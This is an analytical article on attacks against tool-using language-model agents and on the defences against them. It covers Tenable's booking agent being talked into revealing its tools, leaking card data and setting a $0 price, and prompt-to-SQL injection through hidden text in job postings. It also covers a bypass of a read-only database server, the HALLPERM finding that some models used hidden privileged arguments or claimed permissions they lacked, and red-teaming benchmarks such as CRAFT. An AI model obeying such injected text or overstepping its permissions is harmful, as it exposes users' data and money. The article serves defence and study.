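In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) doubts that repairs of this sort are enough. He accepts that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but argues that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this application. This is a strong argument against trying to recognise hostile wording. It is weaker against comparing email addresses, which doesn't depend on wording, but is strong again wherever the model itself decides whether somebody owns an account. SecurityWeek reports that Meta had deployed the assistant partly to help users verify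 ownership.

Meta appears not to have announced a relaunch by early December 2026, or to have published the results of the wider review of recovery systems that it promised in June. A relaunched tool will have to handle owners who have lost access to both their account and their old mailbox. Such an owner gives an unfamiliar address for the same reason an attacker does, and the assistant makes the same call for both, which may be why Meta could not separate the two in its count. A strict comparison with the address on file rejects both. The owner then needs some other proof that predates the request, such as a phone number or device already attached to the account, and those who have none must go through a slow manual review. The CyberSec Guru, as quoted by Krebs on Security, says this takes weeks for a valuable account, and presumes that Meta built the assistant to spare people that delay.

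## A booking agent that let a customer set the price, and what schema validation catches

Meta's recovery tool failed because two acceptable values did not belong together, but a booking agent failed because of a single value. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), by the security company Tenable, showed how a customer could cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0 by telling the agent to change it. Nobody lost money, because Tenable had built the agent itself and filled its records with invented names and card numbers. It built the agent in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents without writing code.

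The agent kept its bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists. It created, retrieved and changed them with the functions `create item`, `get item` and `update item`. According to Mexico Business News' *No-Code AI Agents Vulnerable to Data Theft, Fraud*, it had instructions to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything.

Tenable's researchers first asked the agent which tools it had, and it refused. They then presented the same request as part of the agent's own instructions, and it listed every action with a description. When they asked for the bookings numbered 23 to 25, it returned all three, including credit card details. Finally, they told it to change the price, and it called `update item` with the new price.

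Both functions could do more than Tenable intended. The agent had `update item` so that customers could change their travel dates or the number of guests, but the permission also covered the price. Tenable had chosen `get item` over a similar function, `get items`, to limit customers to one booking at a time, but the agent called it once for each booking number. Agents routinely repeat calls this way. In an example from Microsoft's *Get Answers Over SharePoint Lists and Other Structured Data*, an agent compares shipments to London and Sydney by calling one tool twice.

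Limiting the number of calls would have achieved little. OpenAI lets developers allow at most one call per turn, but the model can make another in the next turn. And if booking 24 belonged to somebody else, a single call to retrieve it was enough to leak data. The agent needed code that checked whether the booking belonged to the person asking for it.

Tenable chose the functions and the fields they could reach, so Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* puts rather too much of the blame on the platform when it calls the problem a critical vulnerability in Copilot Studio. But the platform's defaults add to the problem. According to Microsoft's older guide *Use actions with custom copilots (preview)*, the model fills every input from the conversation unless the person building the agent overrides this.

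Tenable doesn't report how many attempts it made, and it sells a product for the problem it describes. Changing the price field also doesn't necessarily make the holiday free, because a billing system that calculated its own price would still charge $1,000. But the demonstration is worrying even without a success rate, because a customer whose request fails can reword it and try again.

### What a schema can express

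Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format for named values. A string goes in quotation marks, a number doesn't, and braces enclose a group of values called an object. JSON Schema is a language for stating "what a JSON document must look like", in the words of Wright and Andrews (2026), in *JSON Schema*, a draft internet standard. A schema for a simplified `update_item` might be:

```json
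{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reservation_id": {"type": "integer"},
    "guests": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 6},
    "meals": {"type": "string", "enum": ["none", "breakfast", "all"]},
    "price": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 20000}
  },
  "required": ["reservation_id", "guests", "meals", "price"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `type` keyword separates values that look alike to a person. *Basic Types* explains that 34 is a valid number but "34" is not, because the quotation marks make it a string, and that 1.82 is a number but not an integer. `minimum` and `maximum` set a range. `enum` limits a value to a fixed list, so a call that asks for "dinner" fails if "dinner" isn't on the list. `required` lists the arguments that must be present, and setting `additionalProperties` to false rejects any argument the schema doesn't define.

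OpenAI's strict mode, which makes calls follow the schema, requires every field to be on the `required` list. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* suggests allowing `null` for fields the developer wants to be optional. Without that, the schema above forces the model to write a price on every call, even when a customer only wants to add breakfast. A broad function therefore has the model supply a price far more often than the business needs.

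### How constrained decoding enforces the schema

A validator reads a finished call and accepts or rejects it. Constrained decoding applies the schema earlier, while the model is still writing. A model produces text one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then removes the tokens that would break the schema. If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *A* is the set of tokens the schema allows at that point, the new probability is

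*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ*ᵤ*∈*A* *p*(*u*) if *v* is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes software that does this by converting the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which symbols can follow which, and recalculating *A* after every token. Once the model has written `"price":`, for example, it can continue with a digit but not a quotation mark, so it can't answer "free".

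With constrained decoding, the model can still answer 0. Suppose each price is a single token, and a hostile request has led the model to give 0 a probability of 72 per cent, 1000 a probability of 8 per cent, and various invalid tokens the remaining 20 per cent. Removing the invalid tokens raises 0 to 90 per cent and 1000 to 10 per cent. The ratio between the two prices stays at nine to one because constrained decoding scales the probabilities of all valid tokens equally. In this example, it makes the attacker's price more likely by removing the malformed calls that would have failed.

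Enforcing a schema works very well for controlling the form of a call. On OpenAI's test of complex schemas, an older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40 per cent of the time. Training a newer model to follow schemas raised the figure to 93 per cent, and adding constrained decoding raised it to 100 per cent. The test measured format, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the values could still be wrong.

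Even the format isn't always guaranteed. A refusal doesn't follow the schema, and neither does an answer cut off at the length limit. OpenAI also turns strict mode off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, and doesn't support `minimum` and `maximum` for fine-tuned models. Support varies in other software too. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compares six constrained decoding frameworks, and separately measures which schema features each claims to support and which it handles in practice. A developer who writes `"maximum": 20000` should therefore check that the chosen library enforces it, and also validate the finished call in ordinary code.

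### The $0 price under five checks

Suppose a customer called Ines has reservation 31, for which the listed price is $1,000. She persuades the agent to make this call, a simplified version of the one in the demonstration:

```json
{
  "name": "update_item",
  "arguments": {"reservation_id": 31, "guests": 2, "meals": "none", "price": 0}
}
```

The code could run the checks that a schema can express, first on the syntax, then on the type of each value, then on its range. The call passes all three, since it is well-formed JSON, 0 is a number, and 0 lies between 0 and 20,000.

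Raising the minimum doesn't help much. If the minimum is $1, Ines can ask for $1. If it is $80, the price of the cheapest room, she still saves $920. Constrained decoding may also hide an attempt to set the price to 0, because a model that can't write 0 will probably write another low price. A validator would have produced an error for staff to investigate.

The fourth check applies the business rule that the price in the call must equal the listed price for the booking. This call fails because its price is 0 and the listed price is 1,000. As with the email address in Meta's case, the code needs data from outside the call, here the booking and the price list.

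The fifth is whether the caller has the right to change that field. Customers don't set prices, so Ines fails it whatever number she asks for. The table compares her call with two others. In one, she adds breakfast at no extra charge and the model repeats the correct price. In the other, a manager waives the charge for the same booking.

| Check | Ines sets $0 | Ines adds free breakfast, price stays $1,000 | Manager sets $0 |
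|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Type | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Range (0 to 20,000) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Price equals the listed price | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Caller may set the price | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The manager's call can be identical to Ines's. The code can identify the requester only from the login session, so a fixed schema can't check permissions. The business rule also needs an exception for managers, or it will block a legitimate waiver.

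The breakfast request exposes a fault in the function. Ines has done nothing wrong, but the schema requires the model to include a price, and the code rejects the call because she isn't allowed to set one. A developer could patch this by comparing the new price with the old, but removing the price parameter from the function is simpler and safer.

### Functions without a price

A narrower function for changing the number of guests might look like this:

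```python
def change_guests(guests, session):
    booking = bookings.owned_by(session.customer_id)
    booking.guests = guests
    booking.price = listed_price(booking)
    booking.save()
```

The schema given to the model contains only `guests`. The application adds `session`, which holds the identity established at login, and the code calculates the price. Even if Ines persuades the model to charge her $0, it has no argument for setting the price. She can't reach booking 24 either, because the code finds the booking from her login. If she had several bookings, she could choose from a list, as long as the code then checked that her choice was on it.

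Ines can still claim to be travelling alone and turn up with a friend, since the code has to take the number of guests from her, but hotels already know how to handle that risk.

Tenable advises companies to go beyond changing the function and restrict write access to particular fields, even if that means splitting the data store. If prices sit in a separate list that the agent can only read, they stay safe even when somebody later gives the agent another broad function by mistake.

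Copilot Studio supports part of this. A builder can replace an input that the model fills with a fixed value, a variable or a formula. A variable protects the booking only if the login sets it, because the customer still controls a variable that takes its value from their message. Microsoft also recommends "scoped tools", mainly to improve accuracy. One example is a tool for Chicago shipments with the city fixed. Another finds a shipment by its tracking number, but its only restriction is a sentence in the description asking the model to write a certain kind of filter. The input still accepts any filter, and a filter is a small piece of code.

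If its functions are narrower, an agent needs more of them. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions for accuracy. A booking agent with separate functions for dates, guests, meals and cancellation can stay well below that, but an assistant for a whole office may need more.

### When the server accepts more than the schema lists

Leaving `price` out of the schema protects it only if the code also ignores any price it receives. Some services accept arguments that their schemas don't mention, and a model might guess them. *HALLPERM*, by Alam, Ahad and colleagues, measured how often this happens.

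They wrote six tools, each with a short schema for the model and a longer set of arguments that the server silently accepted. The schema for a code-running tool, for instance, listed only `code`, but the server also accepted `sandbox`, which could switch off the isolation that keeps the code away from other files. Five of the tools had risky hidden arguments. The sixth, a weather tool, had none and served as a control.

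The requests for the risky tools needed something the visible schema didn't offer, such as deleting log files. The researchers phrased each request in four ways, from a bare instruction to an urgent plea about a server that had gone down. They also used two system prompts, one telling the model to try its best even if the tool lacked the necessary argument, and the other telling it to submit only listed arguments. With 16 models, this made 16 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 768 trials.

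The models submitted a risky hidden argument in 6 of the 768, or 0.78 per cent. All six came from three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and two versions of Qwen2.5, and all involved the messaging and file tools. Alam and colleagues report that the stricter prompt lowered the rate from 0.93 to 0.60 per cent, but with only six cases, the difference is one or two calls and could easily be chance.

The researchers put more weight on the 65.95 per cent of trials in which the model's text claimed or implied a privilege it didn't have. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, wrote that its code would run outside the sandbox, although the call contained only `code` and the server would have run it inside. They treat such claims as a sign of unsafe intent and describe the models' correct calls as a "safety illusion".

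That seems too strong. At least some of the prompts asked outright for the forbidden thing, so a model that only repeated the request could count as claiming it. A keyword filter picked out the suspicious replies, and another language model judged them. Each trial was run once, with no working server behind the tools. A false claim can mislead a user, but the code acts on the call, not the accompanying explanation.

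The 0.78 per cent figure matters more for the attack surface, and it probably understates the rate under hostile use. Nobody in the experiment was trying to make the model use a hidden argument, whereas an attacker who had learned the argument's name could ask for it directly. A server that rejects every argument outside the schema would have stopped all six calls, and it would also stop the attacker's call.

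### Rules for each argument: Progent

Narrow functions suit a business that knows in advance what its customers may do. A general assistant is harder to restrict, because sending email may be the whole point of one task and a way to steal data in the next. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address this with rules that change from task to task. A rule allows or forbids a function depending on its arguments:

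```text
allow  read_emails     when recent == 20
allow  send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

Ordinary code checks each call against the rules before running it. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the code blocks any call that matches no rule. Under the two rules above, an agent can read the latest 20 emails and send Alice a summary on Slack. If one of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the code blocks the attempt because no rule allows `send_email`.

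A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, such as Alice's Slack name. This could let a hostile email loosen the rules, so Progent treats loosening and tightening differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows, and *P*′ the proposed replacement. If

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, makes the comparison, so the decision doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

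Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material an agent reads. With GPT-4o acting as the agent and writing the rules, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. On ASB, a similar benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The AgentDojo result understates the protection Progent can give, because the researchers approved every loosening of the rules automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each loosening, no attack succeeded, and only 6 per cent of updates needed review.

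The rules also worked better because they covered arguments. With a defence that only removed whole tools, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks, because the defence had to block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result may cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The approval step largely answers the second objection, provided somebody reads the requests. The first still stands, and it matters for the booking agent, which would have to depend on handwritten rules.

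Progent assumes that the user is honest. If Ines asks for a price of $0, a model that writes rules from her request may well write one that allows it. Progent's generic policies fit her case better. These are fixed rules that an operator writes and no task can override. The travel company could use them to forbid customers' agents from setting `price` at all. It would have to do so explicitly, because a call that the generic policy doesn't mention passes to the rules written for the task. The two benchmarks use hostile content, not hostile users, so their results don't measure how well this would work. The rule language can compare arguments only with constants or with one another, so a rule can't look up the listed price of a booking.

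### Microsoft's check before each call

Since a public preview began in September 2025, Copilot Studio has let a company connect its agents to a security service that approves or blocks each tool call before it runs. The service can be Microsoft Defender, another firm's product or the company's own code.

According to Microsoft's guide for developers, the agent sends the service the function's definition, the value of every argument, the recent conversation, the results of earlier calls and, where available, the user's identity. In the guide's example, an agent is about to email a customer and BCC an outsider, and the service blocks the call because of the BCC address. The service can only allow or block the whole call, so it can't remove the address and let the rest of the email go.

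A travel company could use this to run the last two checks in the table. Its code would look up the listed price, identify Ines as a customer, and block any `update item` call that changed the amount. Ines would have to be logged in, because a public chatbot may have no user identity to send.

Defender's standard protection is less certain to catch the $0 price. Microsoft says it looks for suspicious or high-risk actions, such as known patterns of prompt injection. In one of the three scenarios Microsoft describes, which resembles the start of Tenable's test, an attacker questions a support chatbot to find out what it can do, and Defender detects the probing and blocks the resulting tool calls. But a customer who already knew about `update item` could skip the probing, and a polite request to correct the price of a booking doesn't look much like an attack. Microsoft gives no detection rates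 for the scenarios, and Tenable doesn't mention whether its agent had the protection switched on.

If the service doesn't answer within one second, the call goes ahead by default, so a service too overloaded to answer in time offers no protection. Microsoft lets administrators block the call instead, which seems the better setting for any function that can change a price. An administrator has to set up the connection, and it doesn't cover "classic" agents, which don't let a model plan their steps. Microsoft has since extended Defender's protection to agents from other companies and agents that run on a user's own machine, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender Adds Runtime Protection for AI Agents in Agent 365*.

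### What a valid call guarantees

Defender's judgement may depend on how a request sounds, but if the code enforces a schema, no wording can get a call past it with a missing argument, an unlisted argument or a value outside the allowed range. A developer can therefore use the schema to list everything an attacker could do with one call. For `change_guests`, which accepts one to six guests, the list has six entries. For `update_item`, it has 360,018 entries for each reservation, even with prices in whole dollars, and the schema doesn't restrict customers to their own reservations.

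The validation result depends only on the call and the schema, so it can't reflect anything the schema leaves out, such as who is logged in, what the booking costs today or how many calls came before. Developers can supply some of this by generating a new schema for each session. When Ines logs in, the code could limit the `enum` for `reservation_id` to 31, so that neither she nor the model could name booking 24. OpenAI allows up to 1,000 enumerated values in a schema, which is plenty for one customer's bookings.

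Even that schema can't show whether Ines typed the number of guests or the model read it in a stranger's email. Similarly, no check on the call alone could have shown that the Halden invoice was forged.

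## Arguments that contain SQL, shell commands or file paths

The schema for `change_guests` limits an attacker to six possible calls. A function that takes a database query can have an equally short schema, with one required string, but it allows too many calls to list. SQL, the language most databases use, has statements for reading, changing and deleting records, and often for other operations. The documentation for duckdb-mcp, which connects models to the DuckDB database, mentions statements that load program libraries, attach other databases or change security settings. The schema accepts all of these statements because they are strings.

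A string argument carries this risk when the receiving function passes it to an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in some language. The model is then writing a program, even though the schema describes an ordinary argument. A function that only stores a customer's name doesn't carry this risk, because it can do only one thing with the string.

Developers can overlook arguments that work like this. Researchers at the security company Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found a flaw in the one for Apache Doris, an analytics database. The server checked the `query` argument but not `db_name`, which it pasted in front of the query, so `db_name` could contain whole SQL statements. In a small server for SQLite databases, the vulnerable argument was the name of an output file, according to VulDB's *dubydu sqlite-mcp up to 0.1.0*.

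### Prompt-to-SQL injection

When a language model generates an application's SQL, an attacker can write plain English and have the model produce the SQL, instead of writing it themselves as in ordinary SQL injection. Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) named this prompt-to-SQL injection in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. The peer-reviewed version of their study is *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025).

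The researchers built a job site with a chatbot that could query a table of users and a table of job postings. LangChain sent each question to GPT-3.5 with a description of the tables, ran the SQL that came back, and gave the results to the model to write an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard. They tried seven attacks, 20 times each, on an agent that could run several queries per question. They also tried six of them on a simpler chatbot that ran only one query, leaving out the seventh because it needed more than one.

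Because LangChain's standard prompt prohibited nothing, plain requests were enough to make the chatbot delete a table, change a user's record and list everyone's contact details. The researchers then added rules to the prompt, one of which banned SQL statements that change data. The chatbot still followed this rule when bluntly told to ignore it, but broke it after a longer message that gave the model a new role and included a made-up record of the deletion succeeding. Another rule limited answers to the records of the person asking, and the attacker got around it by claiming to be someone else.

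The last two attacks hid text in a job posting. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. The other made the agent replace a user's email address with the attacker's and then answer the original question normally. The attacker could then request a password reset, and a check like the one Meta promised would pass, because the attacker's address would be on file.

Every attack worked in all 20 runs, except that the agent repeated the false claim about jobs only 60 per cent of the time. The attacks were therefore repeatable, but these rates are weak evidence of how likely a new attacker is to succeed, because the researchers tried many attacks and picked seven to present.

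The researchers also tested six other models. Two were too unreliable to run the agent. On the rest, every attack worked at least partly, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address without hiding it properly. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate. The email attack failed on it in the 2023 version of the study but worked by 2025. These models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably refuse more of the requests.

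Two hired analysts attacked five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 combinations of attack, application and model that the applications' designs allowed. Those designs did more to stop attacks than the choice of model. Dataherald's code, for example, blocked any query that changes data, which ruled out both the direct deletion and the email attack. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) say that GPT-4's greater resistance is incidental and should not be relied on. They also acknowledge that public reports of attackers destroying customer databases this way remain rare.

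### A read-only server that could write

It is difficult to block database changes in code. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL databases was supposed to let models read data but not alter it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how an attacker could bypass this restriction.

The server offered a function called `query`, whose `sql` argument was a string. It began a read-only transaction, ran the string and then cancelled the transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and PostgreSQL blocks changes inside a read-only one. But the server's database library accepted several statements in one string. An attacker's first statement could end the transaction, and the next could delete every table.

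In Datadog's scenario, a chatbot user asks the model to run such a string, supposedly to prepare for a migration. Datadog doesn't report how often a model would comply. The compliance rate matters less here than it did for Freysa, because the server was meant to keep the data safe even when the model complied.

A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but did not publish a fixed package. In August, people were still downloading the vulnerable package 21,000 times a week. Anthropic's reference server for SQLite also had an injection flaw, and developers had copied its code more than 5,000 times before the company archived it, according to Trend Micro.

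The fix to the PostgreSQL server makes the database accept only one statement per call and discards the connection afterwards. Previously, the server reused connections, so an attacker could set a connection's time limit to one millisecond and make other people's queries fail. A restricted database account would not have prevented this.

Akamai found a similar mistake in a server for the Apache Pinot database, which checked only that a query began with the word SELECT. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had two such flaws in its own PostgreSQL server. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin from 4 September, reports that the server's list of forbidden SQL was incomplete. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), published five days later, describes an export statement that could run operating-system commands on the database's machine, even in the default read-only mode, if the server connected through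 an account with sufficient privileges.

Each of these checks used a query's text to predict what the database would do. AWS now calls a database account with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database enforces those privileges whatever SQL it receives.

### One value instead of a whole query

Suppose an airline's assistant answers questions about its flights, and a traveller asks which gate flight 123 leaves from. In one design, the assistant has a function `run_query(sql)`, and the model writes the whole query:

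```sql
SELECT gate FROM flights WHERE flight_number = '123'
```

In the other, which simplifies an example from Google's *Tools*, a guide to the company's database connector, the developer writes the query in advance:

```python
def find_gate(flight_number):
    return db.fetch(
        "SELECT gate FROM flights WHERE flight_number = $1",
        flight_number)
```

`find_gate` uses a parameterised query, in which `$1` marks the place for a value, and the model supplies only that value, "123". The database interprets the SQL without the value, so the value can't alter the query's structure. If the model supplied a deletion statement instead of a number, the database would look for a flight with that text as its name and find none. No value can make `find_gate` read the passenger list or delete a table, whereas with `run_query` only the database account's permissions prevent that.

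Suppose the traveller forwards an email that mistakenly gives the flight number as 132. The model passes on 132, and the traveller goes to the wrong gate. Both designs allow this, because a parameterised query ensures only that the database treats the value as data and doesn't check whether it is correct. If the function looked up bookings, a wrong value could return a stranger's record. Google's connector can fill an argument such as a user ID from the login, much as `change_guests` got its customer from the session.

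A placeholder can't stand for the name of a table or column. For those, Google offers "template parameters", which the connector inserts into the SQL as text. Google warns that they are prone to injection. A developer who lets travellers sort their results should therefore give the model a fixed list of column names.

Older tools for catching SQL injection don't make `run_query` safe. Pedro and colleagues explain that these tools depend on a template with gaps for outside input, whereas here the model writes the entire statement. They recommend parameterised queries, but a function that uses one, such as `find_gate`, can answer only one kind of question. If the traveller asks which flights to Oslo ran late twice last week, somebody has to write another function. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that predefined queries require developers to predict all the data that future tasks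 will need. That seems manageable for an airline's help desk, but it would defeat the purpose of an assistant for data analysts, whose job is to ask new questions.

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model chooses from seven general functions, such as `read_records` and `update_record`, and ordinary code writes the SQL. Microsoft chose this design mainly for accuracy, because models tend to make subtle errors when they write complex queries. All seven functions are on by default, including `delete_record`, and the announcement's setup example gives anonymous users every permission on a table of customers. An assistant set up that way could still delete customer records, even though it couldn't write SQL.

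### Limits for assistants that write their own SQL

A read-only database account is the obvious starting point for an analyst's assistant. The database then rejects any attempt to delete data, however the query is phrased. The assistant also can't make changes its user wants, but a developer can add narrow functions for those.

A read-only account can still expose private data because, as Pedro and colleagues noted in 2023, permission to read a table usually covers everyone's rows. Their remedy was to rewrite each query before running it. If user 5 asks for all email addresses, the rewritten query first filters the table to user 5's own record, then selects the addresses from it. This added less than two milliseconds, but it works only if the rewriting code recognises every reference to a protected table. PostgreSQL avoids that weakness by restricting rows itself, though AWS warns that the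 most powerful accounts bypass the restriction.

Permitted queries can also reveal a secret in combination, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, point out. Suppose an analyst may see average salaries but not individual ones. The average for a team of ten is 50,000 euros, and the average for the nine members other than Priya is 49,000. Priya's salary is then

10 × 50,000 − 9 × 49,000 = 59,000 euros.

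When each query in an attack looks harmless by itself, catching the attack requires a record of earlier queries. Wang and colleagues also warn about valid queries that are heavy enough to slow the database for everyone. A time limit helps, but it will also cut off some legitimate analysis.

None of this removes hostile text from the rows that a query returns. To catch such text, Pedro and colleagues had another model inspect the results before the chatbot read them. It caught 99.55 per cent of 1,120 hostile prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. However, they had used a language model to produce many of the hostile prompts from an existing set. They also don't describe any attacks adapted to this guard, and an attacker who could test against it might do better.

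### Shell commands and file paths

A shell is a program that runs other programs in response to typed commands. Command injection happens when untrusted text becomes part of such a command. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) argue that the model usually gives attackers a way to reach an existing weakness of this kind rather than creating a new one.

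Code can avoid the shell by starting a program directly and passing it a list of arguments. As with a parameterised query, a value then can't add a second command. But the program still interprets its arguments, and its options can change what it does. A program for searching files may have an option that runs another program on every file it finds. A rule that approves the search program by name also approves the use of that option. AWS's export statement was similar, since it normally copies data but has a form that starts a program.

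A safer design is for the code to fix the program and its options, and for the model to supply only a value that the program can't mistake for an option. This works for a narrow job such as converting a document. A coding assistant needs many programs and options, which is one reason such products often ask the user to approve commands.

File paths have a small language of their own. Two dots mean "go up one folder", and a link can lead somewhere else entirely, so a path that starts in the reports folder may end outside it. Path normalisation works out the final location before the code decides whether to allow it:

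```python
path = (REPORTS / name).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
    raise PermissionError("outside the reports folder")
```

Here `REPORTS` is the full path of the permitted folder. The code has to compare whole folder names, because a plain text comparison would accept a folder called `reports-private`. The user loses access to files kept elsewhere, and the model can still open the wrong report in the permitted folder. In Hardy's story, the billing file was in the compiler's own directory, so confining the compiler to that directory would not have protected it. Normalisation would not necessarily have stopped the SQLite flaw either, where a file name ended up in a query.

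A sandbox limits the damage when these checks fail. It is an isolated environment that contains only the files a task needs and often has no network connection. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, describes one as essential when an agent can run Python code. The isolation also blocks useful work, such as downloading a software library or sending a report. An agent that has to do this work needs a way out of the sandbox, which hostile code may also be able to use. The sandbox also has to isolate the machine where the code runs. Sandboxing AWS's MCP server would not have contained the export flaw, because the command ran on the database's machine.

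## Benchmarks of agents attacked by users and by outside content

A sandbox limits the damage from a bad tool call, and a narrow function prevents some bad calls. Researchers use benchmarks to estimate how often an attacker can get an agent to make a bad call. These are sets of test cases in which an agent does simulated work while under attack. Most report a percentage, which can vary widely for the same model because benchmarks differ in who attacks, how hard the attacker tries and what counts as success.

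### How a benchmark arrives at its score

Suppose a researcher wants to test the bank's payment assistant. She first builds an environment, a simulated bank with accounts, an inbox and functions that read or change them. She then writes ordinary tasks, such as paying the March invoice from Halden Plumbing, and attacker goals, such as moving money to account ZK-9914. The attack also needs an injection point, where hostile text can enter. Here it is the body of an email the assistant will read while looking for the invoice, but in a test of hostile users it is the conversation itself.

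After each run, a scoring rule compares the bank's records with those from before:

```python
def task_done(before, after):
    return after.paid_to("HP-2071") - before.paid_to("HP-2071") == 480

def attack_succeeded(before, after):
    return after.paid_to("ZK-9914") > before.paid_to("ZK-9914")
```

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores its cases with code of this kind. A language model could judge each run instead, but text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. The first version of AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals across four environments (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking). It pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, so the 16 banking tasks and nine banking goals make 144 cases, and the four environments together make 629.

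*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo now has more than 900 such pairs. The paper also describes a control in which AgentDojo gives the model each attacker goal on its own, as if it were the user's request. If the model can't carry out the goal as a direct request, its failure to do so under attack is not evidence that it resisted.

This produces three measures. Suppose the researcher has ten ordinary tasks and five attacker goals. Without an attack, the assistant completes eight of the ten tasks, so its benign utility is 80 per cent. Pairing each task with each goal gives 50 attacked runs. The attacker succeeds in 12 of them, an attack success rate of 24 per cent. In 30, the assistant completes the user's task and does nothing harmful, so its utility under attack is 60 per cent. In the remaining eight, neither the user nor the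 attacker succeeds, perhaps because the assistant noticed the hostile email and stopped work.

The attack success rate means little without the other two, because an assistant that refused every request would have a perfect rate of zero but be useless to the bank.

### Hostile users: CRAFT and tau-break

Benchmarks of customer-service agents have usually assumed an honest customer. One, τ-bench, gives an agent a set of functions and the policies of an airline or a shop, and a second model plays the customer. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, converts it into τ-break, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids.

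To find suitable airline cases, they ran an agent with no policy on all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks. If *A*ᶠ is the set of actions this agent took and *A*ᵍ the set of correct ones, then the candidates for forbidden actions are

Δ*A* = *A*ᶠ \ *A*ᵍ

which means everything in the first set that isn't in the second. The researchers inspected these by hand and kept 20 tasks that involved a real violation, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. For the shop, they added a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions, which gave another 30 cases. An attack succeeds only if the agent takes the forbidden action. If it gets confused and does nothing, the attack has failed.

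The attacker, CRAFT, is a group of language models with separate roles. One identifies the parts of the policy that block the customer's request, another plans a deception, a third lists true facts that the customer should not mention, and a fourth holds the conversation, which can last 30 turns. For example, a customer who wants to cancel a basic economy ticket might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning the fare type.

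With GPT-4o as both attacker and airline agent, CRAFT got the agent to take the forbidden action in 70.0 per cent of conversations (56 of 80). Emotional pressure worked in 50.0 per cent, and a well-known jailbreak called "Do Anything Now" in 35.0 per cent. Customers who asked without any strategy succeeded in 42.5 per cent, more often than those who used the jailbreak. That baseline suggests that much of CRAFT's success came from an agent that was already bad at applying its policy. Most of CRAFT's improvement over the baseline came from deception, since the rate fell to 46.6 per cent when the researchers removed the component that planned it.

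The shop's agent was much harder to cheat. CRAFT got GPT-4o to skip authentication in only 2.5 per cent of conversations (three out of 120), though it succeeded in 31.7 per cent against the open model Qwen2.5. Nakash and colleagues stress that agents can fail to follow even this simple rule, but the GPT-4o result looks more encouraging than that. One likely reason is that the shop's agent had a verification function to call, whereas the airline's agent could accept a false story about insurance.

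A dishonest customer can hang up and try again, so the researchers ran each case four times and also report the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, they estimate it as

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a case that fell in two runs out of four, pass@1 is 50 per cent and pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or about 83 per cent. Over all the airline cases, CRAFT's rate against GPT-4o rose from 70.0 per cent with one attempt to 85.0 per cent with four.

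Telling the model that the policy outranked the customer did little to stop CRAFT. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply helped more, but CRAFT still succeeded in over 80 per cent of cases when given four attempts, averaged over five models.

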